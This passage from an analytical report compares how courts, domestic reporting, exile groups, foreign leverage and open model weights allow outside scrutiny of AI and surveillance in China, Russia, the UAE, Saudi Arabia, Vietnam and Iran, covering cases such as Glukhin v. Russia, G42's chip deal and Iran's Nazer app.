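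Politics can affect how researchers interpret even a genuine document. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, concludes from the Geedge files that Beijing is systematically equipping foreign governments to copy its internet controls. The files are strong evidence that a company with close ties to a state laboratory sells such equipment, but weaker evidence that Beijing directs the sales, since the company could be seeking customers on its own. Vanderbilt has studied another Chinese firm, GoLaxy, which Benson and Goldstein say uses AI personas to influence people online. Defense One was more careful about GoLaxy, noting that nobody had publicly confirmed that the government directly controls it.

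The charge fits other investigators less well. Human Rights Watch takes no government money and regularly criticises the United States. IPVM is funded by subscriptions, and it drew attention to the American Nvidia chips in Huawei's test. Readers also don't have to trust investigators who publish their evidence. Human Rights Watch released its screenshots, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's Wicked Problems Lab has put the GoLaxy documents in a public archive. Beijing could answer most of these findings by letting independent visitors inspect the systems, but it has not done so.

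### What the methods can find out about AI developers

Some of these techniques already work on companies that build frontier models. Researchers can use tenders to identify police forces that buy systems based on DeepSeek. Business Standard reports that police bureaus have been racing to use DeepSeek's models for predictive policing. Experiments can uncover the filters in chatbots as well as those in WeChat. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, examines whole chatbot services, because training a model to refuse is too unreliable to satisfy China's censorship laws by itself. It therefore covers parts of the service that foreign tests of downloaded weights miss.

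A surveillance system has to be deployed to be useful. Police need an app, suppliers need a specification, and thousands of officials need training, so documents can leak from many places. A developer can test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities without any of this. It doesn't issue a tender, and only a few of its employees read the results.

Leaks are the exception, since Geedge's files included records of research meetings about a product that may never have been finished. But researchers can't count on leaks, and an accidental exposure may not reveal what they need. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' conversations and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company. The discovery embarrassed DeepSeek and probably protected its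 users, but Wiz did not report finding any safety tests.

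## Russia, the Gulf states, Vietnam and Iran

Several governments restrict the press almost as tightly as China's. Reporters Without Borders' *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026* (2026) places China 178th of 180 countries, Iran 177th, Saudi Arabia 176th, Vietnam 174th, Russia 172nd and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) 158th. But countries with similar ranks differ widely in what outsiders can do about AI. Russians sued over the Moscow police's cameras and later won a judgment abroad. Iranians have had to smuggle out most of what the world knows about Iran's surveillance cameras. In the Gulf, the American government has more influence over AI companies than any local critic does.

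### Two lawsuits against Moscow's cameras

Alyona Popova, a Russian lawyer and feminist activist, learned about Moscow's cameras when the authorities used a high-resolution security image to fine her for picketing outside the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. She sued in October 2019. Russia's law on personal data generally requires written consent to process biometric data, and she argued that the cameras violated that law and the constitution's guarantee of privacy, according to Meduza's *Feminist activist sues Moscow for implementing facial recognition technology in public cameras* (2019).

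She named the Moscow police, the city's information technology department and the regional office of the communications regulator as defendants. They replied that besides identifying people, the cameras helped to find snow near apartment buildings, according to Interfax's *Court declines suit against Moscow authorities contesting legality of facial recognition system*. A district judge rejected the suit on 6 November 2019.

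Popova sued again, with the opposition politician Vladimir Milov, and made a narrower request. They asked the court to ban face recognition at rallies and order the city to delete the data it had already stored, according to Amnesty International's *Intrusive facial recognition technology must not be used to crackdown* (2020). They lost in March 2020. By then the city had more than 105,000 cameras with the technology and had spent at least 3.3 billion roubles ($50 million) on hardware, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian court rules in favor of facial recognition over privacy claims* (2020). Biometric Update's *Moscow court dismisses lawsuit to ban facial biometrics surveillance in the city* reported that Popova's lawyer concluded Russians had no legal defence left against face recognition.

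Popova lost both of her suits to restrain the police, but officials had to defend the system in public at the hearings. No similar suit against Chinese police cameras has become widely known. Guo Bing had more success with his suit in Hangzhou, but he was suing a zoo rather than the police.

Roskomsvoboda, a Russian digital rights group, supplied Popova's lawyer, Sarkis Darbinyan, and ran a campaign called "Ban Cam" to suspend face recognition until the city could show that it was transparent and secure. Popova's own petition had only about 1,400 signatures in October 2019, according to Human Rights Watch. Darbinyan told DW that the city had asked Sitronics, a company it planned to hire for more cameras, to work out whether Russian law allowed face recognition and, if it didn't, to draft a law that did.

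In 2020, as a test, Roskomsvoboda volunteer Anna Kuznetsova sent her own photograph to an anonymous seller on the messaging app Telegram and paid about $200. Within days she had a list of the places where Moscow's cameras had recorded her face over the previous month. Investigators reportedly traced the leak to two police officers. Without seeing any of the city's software, she had shown that the system endangered ordinary people, because a stalker could have bought the same list.

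### *Glukhin v. Russia*

Russians who lost in Russian courts could once complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against members of the Council of Europe. The court's *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was the first judgment by an international court on whether face recognition was compatible with human rights.

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not give Glukhin's name, but the police identified him in less than two days. They arrested him at a metro station on 30 August and, by his account, told him the face-recognition cameras had found him.

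A lone protester in Russia usually doesn't have to notify the authorities, but a protest using a "quickly (de)assembled object" does require notice. The Moscow court decided that Glukhin's cardboard figure was such an object and gave him the maximum fine of 20,000 roubles (about €283).

In Strasbourg, Glukhin had to prove that the police had used face recognition, but no document recorded it. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology or to notify the people they identified with it. The judges asked the Russian government whether the police had used it, and the government did not answer. They also read a January 2022 report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights and media project that tracks political arrests. OVD-Info had compared the many arrests made after protests had ended with the police paperwork, which typically recorded only that an officer had "identified"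 someone. Since nobody had offered another explanation for the speed of Glukhin's identification, the judges accepted that the police had used face recognition.

The court's reasoning in Glukhin's case could also help people outside Russia. Most secret uses of AI leave the victim with a suspicious result and no record of its cause. If a court expects the victim to produce that record, the police can win by not keeping one. In this case, the court counted the Russian government's silence against it, and careful work by an independent group made up for the missing record.

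The Court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression and awarded him €9,800. He had not blocked traffic, damaged property or hurt anyone, so his offence was far too minor to justify such an intrusive search. The judges also strongly doubted that Russian law was adequate, because it did not limit when police could use face recognition or whom they could look for. But they did not prohibit the technology. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the judgment leaves room for police to use it if detailed rules and safeguards are in place. A government could therefore respond to the judgment by improving its written rules while continuing to use face recognition.

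Russia left the European human rights convention on 16 September 2022, after the Council of Europe expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine. The European Court of Human Rights can only hear complaints against Russia about events before that date. Under a Russian law of June 2022, the country will not carry out the Court's judgments that became final after 15 March 2022. The judgment in Glukhin v. Russia, a facial recognition case, became final in October 2023. Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras by 2022, and people they filmed at a protest in 2023 could not take a complaint to any court outside Russia.

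### Exile and the end of domestic criticism

Many of the people who challenged the cameras have since faced reprisals for their activism. Milov left Russia in 2021, and a Moscow court sentenced him in his absence to eight years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army. The justice ministry declared both OVD-Info and Roskomsvoboda "foreign agents", a label that brings burdensome reporting duties and deters donors and partners. The authorities were suppressing the whole opposition, including critics of surveillance, rather than punishing criticism of face recognition alone.

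Russia held 48 journalists in April 2026, more than any country except China, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia has slipped even further down the press freedom rankings* (2026). Many other Russian journalists work from abroad, including the staff of Meduza and The Moscow Times. Russia has declared both outlets "undesirable", so a resident who works with them risks prosecution. But exiled journalists write in Russian for millions of readers, and the best of them have sources inside the country. Russia therefore has a larger independent press than China, though most of it has to operate abroad.

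Foreign governments can use the reporters' findings, but they have little left to threaten Russia with. In July 2023 the European Union imposed sanctions on NtechLab, which supplied Moscow's face-recognition software, and on the city's information technology department. The sanctions made it harder for NtechLab to do business in Europe, but Moscow kept its cameras running.

### How Russia's AI law shrank

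In 2026 Russia adopted its first general law on AI. The digital ministry published a draft on 18 March and took comments until 15 April. According to a summary by the law firm KKMP (2026), anyone who let AI alone make a decision affecting a citizen's rights would have had to tell the citizen. People could have appealed against such decisions by state bodies, claimed compensation for unlawful use of AI and, in cases the government chose, insisted on a service without AI. The draft could have helped someone whose benefits an automated system had stopped, but it would not have helped Glukhin, because it exempted defence, state security and policing.

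Rusbase's report on the revised bill (2026) says companies and trade associations complained that the rules would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40% and delay new products. In June the government produced a shorter text, renamed "On Support for the Development of AI Technologies". Kommersant's *Neural Networks by the Billion* (2026) reports that it applied only to large foundation models with more than a billion parameters and left liability to existing law. According to the technology site vc.ru, the bill was cut from 21 articles to 13 and kept duties only for developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, two categories of Russian-made AI that can receive state support. These developers must make their models safe, write rules for their use and keep technical documents. The new text appears to drop the citizens' rights in the March draft. Popova probably couldn't have used it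 against Moscow's cameras either, since face-recognition software is not normally a large foundation model.

The Duma held its first reading on 7 July and passed the law the next day. According to Kommersant's report on the first reading (2026), a deputy minister told the chamber that the ministry had discussed the bill widely with business and state bodies, but he did not mention citizens' groups. Irina Filatova, a Communist deputy, objected that the bill stated its aim of protecting people and society only in very general terms. The ministry promised initial proposals by the autumn. The speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said deputies would have to return to the main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's notice of the law's adoption (2026).

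President Vladimir Putin signed the law on 26 July, Vedomosti reported, and it took effect on 1 September, except for some provisions that start later. The models must comply with Russia's "traditional spiritual and moral values", and the government may decide where only Russian models are allowed, according to Kommersant's report on the final vote (2026). The law could therefore pose less risk to a company that ignored evidence that its model was dangerous than to one whose chatbot offended the state's idea of morality.

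Russia's main AI developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, an internet company. Neither is at the frontier. Outsiders can test some of their work because Sber published the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with about 700 billion parameters, in November 2025. But a foreign laboratory would have to find time to examine a model that few people outside Russia use, and a Russian group that published an embarrassing result would face the same risks as Roskomsvoboda.

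### The UAE: American chips as leverage

The UAE has much greater ambitions in AI and even fewer domestic critics. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, the country's largest AI company. The government's Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state university in Abu Dhabi, makes the K2 models. An Emirati journalist who investigated any of these institutions would in effect be investigating the ruling family.

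The UAE has no general AI law. Its federal data protection law of 2021 exempts government data and the security services, and a cybercrime law from the same year makes it an offence to spread rumours or false news online. Financial districts in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have English-language commercial courts with foreign judges. A bank could sue a software supplier there over a faulty AI system, but a resident could not use these courts to find out whether the police had scanned her face.

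The case of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, shows what can happen to a source. In August 2016 he received text messages that promised information about torture if he clicked on a link. He forwarded them to Citizen Lab, which found that the link would have installed spyware on his iPhone. Apple released a security update for iPhones worldwide within about two weeks. His evidence passed the first three steps of an outside check faster than almost any evidence about AI has. The Emirati authorities arrested Mansoor the following March. A court later sentenced him to ten years for insulting the state, and he is still in prison.

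Foreign reporters have done most of the investigating. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a spying tool. The newspaper and others traced the app to companies connected with G42. ToTok denied the accusation, but Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Both companies could act within days, without the agreement of an Emirati court or regulator.

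The American government has more influence over G42 because the company needs advanced chips, mostly from Nvidia, and these require an export licence. American officials feared that G42 would pass technology to China, where it had invested and bought equipment. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment and sell its Chinese investments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies signed an agreement on security and the responsible use of AI that their governments had helped to negotiate. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements.

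No Chinese developer has accepted conditions from a foreign government as extensive as G42's. Those conditions changed whom G42 did business with and gave American officials a view of its data centres. But the officials mainly wanted to know where the chips were and whether Chinese companies could use them. Suppose a technician in Abu Dhabi discovered that the police were running face recognition on G42's computers to identify people at a vigil. She would have to send the evidence abroad at her own risk, and it might achieve nothing, whereas evidence that the chips had gone to a Chinese company would give the American government a clear reason to act. The public can't check how well G42 keeps its promises, because the reports go to officials and the full agreements are unpublished.

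The leverage also depends on who is in office. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a planned rule that would have limited chip sales to most countries, and announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners, including OpenAI. That September the New York Times reported that an Emirati fund chaired by Tahnoon had used a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto company for a $2 billion investment, shortly before the White House agreed to give the UAE far more chips. The newspaper did not find proof that one deal was payment for the other, but a government is poorly placed to inspect a country's companies when its leader profits from that country's investments.

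Outsiders have learned more about the models themselves. In September 2025 the Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and claimed that it matched much larger systems. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich checked the claim and found that K2 Think's training data contained 87 of the 173 problems in one of the mathematics tests, and that the comparison had disadvantaged some rival models. They could check because the developers had published the weights and said which data they had used. The university later published a new model, K2-V2, with its training data and code. This is more than DeepSeek or Alibaba discloses about its leading models, so an authoritarian government's own university can be more open than a private company.

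G42 has also published a safety framework, which covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues, whose own organisation had helped to write it, ranked it third among the frameworks they graded, which were generally weak. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had no framework to grade. The difference is probably due in part to G42's American partners, since a company that wants Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money benefits from looking responsible in Washington. The Technology Innovation Institute, which has less need of Microsoft's approval, promised a framework in Seoul in 2024 but was still on the list of companies without one the next year.

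### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia set up its national AI company, Humain, in May 2025. Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. It offers an Arabic chatbot based on the ALLaM model. The Saudi Data and AI Authority both promotes AI and enforces the country's data protection law, which became fully enforceable in September 2024. The country has no general AI statute, but it issued a draft responsible AI policy in April 2026, according to Buza and Giardini (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

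Saudi citizens can comment on a draft like this one, but they would be wise to keep to technical suggestions. CBS News reports that in 2025 Saudi Arabia executed Turki al-Jasser, a journalist whom the authorities had linked to anonymous posts about corruption in the royal family. Exile is not safe either. Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the country's Istanbul consulate in 2018, and an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee in 2022 of passing users' personal information to Saudi officials. A Humain engineer who wanted to send a test result to a reporter abroad would have to worry about the reporter's safety and whether the messaging app would keep the message private.

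Humain received the same chip allowance as G42 in November 2025, under similar conditions. But G42 had to give up established business in China to satisfy the Americans, whereas Humain was a new company with much less to lose. Outsiders also have less to examine at Humain. The Saudi authority published a small, seven-billion-parameter version of ALLaM, but Humain runs the larger version as its own service. No grader of safety frameworks has assessed Humain, apparently because it has not published a framework.

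### Vietnam: a law written in a few months

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a law on AI on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It is broader than Russia's and sorts AI systems into three levels of risk. Companies must classify their own systems, and those with high-risk systems must assess them and report serious incidents. The law does not apply to AI used only for defence, security or secret communications. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces a separate law on personal data that took effect in January 2026.

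Vietnam's science ministry published a draft of the AI law in the autumn of 2025 and invited comments. Law firms, business associations and foreign technology companies had staff who could respond in the short time available, and they had reasons to want simpler rules. A group that spoke for people under surveillance would have struggled to exist. Vietnam requires associations to operate under official supervision, and activists who tried to use formal channels have gone to prison. Dang Dinh Bach, an environmental lawyer, belonged to a network that wanted to help monitor the country's trade agreement with the European Union. In January 2022 a court sentenced him to five years in prison for tax evasion, a charge his supporters consider a pretext.

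Writers in Vietnam are in similar danger. In February 2025 a Hanoi court sentenced Truong Huy San, one of the country's best-known journalists, to 30 months for Facebook posts criticising its leaders. The state press reports on online fraud and deepfakes, which the government also wants to stop. But a journalist looking into how the police use face recognition would be investigating the ministry that arrests journalists.

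Exile groups provide some of the missing information. In March 2024 The 88 Project, an American organisation that supports Vietnamese political prisoners, published a secret Communist Party directive. It told officials to prevent independent political groups from forming and to watch foreign funding more closely as Vietnam opened up to trade. The directive was not about AI, but it shows that officials see independent organisations as a security problem even when their subject is harmless.

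Foreign governments could in theory press Vietnam to allow more scrutiny, because it exports heavily to the United States and the European Union and its companies need foreign chips and investment. But Bach's case suggests that trade partners have not made independent scrutiny a condition that Vietnam has to take seriously. Vietnam also has no developer close to the frontier, so foreign testers have little reason to study its models.

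### Iran: evidence from people who left

The most important investigation of AI in Iran came from the United Nations. Jina Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died in September 2022 after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Niloufar Hamedi, a reporter for the Tehran newspaper Shargh, visited the hospital and helped publicize the case. The authorities arrested her and Elaheh Mohammadi, who had reported on the funeral, and held both for more than a year. Protests over Amini's death led the UN Human Rights Council to set up a fact-finding mission that November, so Iranian journalists had helped start an investigation that the government could not stop.

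Iran did not let the UN fact-finding mission into the country. Over two years, the mission's investigators interviewed 285 victims and witnesses, many of them abroad, and collected more than 38,000 pieces of evidence. Their March 2025 report describes a police app called Nazer, which lets approved users report women in cars without headscarves by entering the number plate, place and time. The app alerts the police and automatically texts the car's registered owner, warning that the police may impound it. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to cover women in ambulances, taxis and public transport. The mission also reported that the authorities had used drones to watch for uncovered women and had installed face-recognition software at the entrance to a Tehran university.

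The evidence is stronger for some of these systems than for others. Thousands of women have received the text messages, and a police official boasted in June 2023 that the police had sent almost a million in two months. But cameras that read number plates could explain those messages as well as face recognition could. A woman who receives a warning while on foot has better evidence of face recognition, though the police might also have traced her phone. Like Glukhin, she can't prove which technology the police used, but no judge will ask the Iranian government to explain and count its silence against it.

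Leaks have answered a few questions about surveillance in Iran. In October 2022 the American news site The Intercept published internal documents from an Iranian phone company describing a system that lets officials locate a subscriber's phone or slow its connection. Industry researchers outside Iran have also traced some of the equipment. In December 2021 IPVM reported that Tiandy, a Chinese camera maker, was supplying Iran's security forces. A year later the United States put Tiandy on its export blacklist and Intel stopped selling it processors, though Iran could still look for another supplier.

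The UN mission has no power to punish anyone. It keeps its evidence for prosecutors in other countries, who may take many years to use it. Iran has no general data protection law that a woman could rely on in the meantime. In December 2024 the government suspended a harsher dress-code law that would have required the police to use more of this technology. Iranian women's open defiance and the fear of new protests explain the suspension better than the foreign reports do.

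### Why the channels differ

The table compares how far each channel works for someone who wants to scrutinise AI.

| | Courts | Domestic reporting | Exile groups | Foreign leverage | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Small wins against businesses | Some, on companies and local officials | Good on surveillance, weak on developers | Access to foreign markets | Many leading models |
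| Russia | Heard cases against police and rejected them; Strasbourg lost since 2022 | Most independent outlets are abroad | Strong | Little left after sanctions | Some, below the frontier |
| UAE | Useful in commercial disputes | Almost none on state-backed AI | Few | Strong, through chips and partners | Falcon and K2 |
| Saudi Arabia | No known challenge to state AI | Almost none | Few, and in danger abroad | Strong, through chips | A small version of ALLaM |
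| Vietnam | No known challenge to state AI | Some, on fraud and deepfakes | Some leaked documents | Possible through trade, little used | A few small models |
| Iran | No known challenge to police AI | Some, at great risk | The main source of evidence | Little left after sanctions | Little of note |

Press freedom explains surprisingly little of this. The UAE has the best press freedom rank of the six countries and probably the fewest domestic critics of its AI companies. Reporters Without Borders' *Jahresbilanz der Pressefreiheit 2025* (2025) lists the other five, but not the UAE, among the ten countries with the most imprisoned journalists. A country can have few journalists in prison because it tolerates them or because almost nobody attempts journalism. Most UAE residents are also foreigners, so the government can often silence an engineer by deportation, which is easier than a trial.

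Independent groups and newspapers in Russia had about two decades to gain experience before the government closed most of them, and Russia had accepted a foreign court's authority in 1998. Popova's lawyers and OVD-Info's researchers grew out of that period, and when they had to leave, they took their skills and contacts with them. China never accepted such a court and has not allowed independent groups the same freedom, so fewer of its exiles have run such a group. Iran's exiles have a large audience at home and a steady supply of witnesses, but their evidence is about the police because Iran has no leading AI developer to investigate.

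Foreign leverage depends on what a government still wants from abroad. Russia and Iran are already under heavy sanctions, so another would do them little further harm. G42 gave up its Chinese partners because it could get something valuable in return. The United States could also have asked it for independent safety tests, and G42 might well have agreed. A similar deal with DeepSeek or Zhipu would be harder. Washington restricts their access to the best chips to slow them down, and it would have to relax those restrictions before it could offer a licence in exchange for an inspection.
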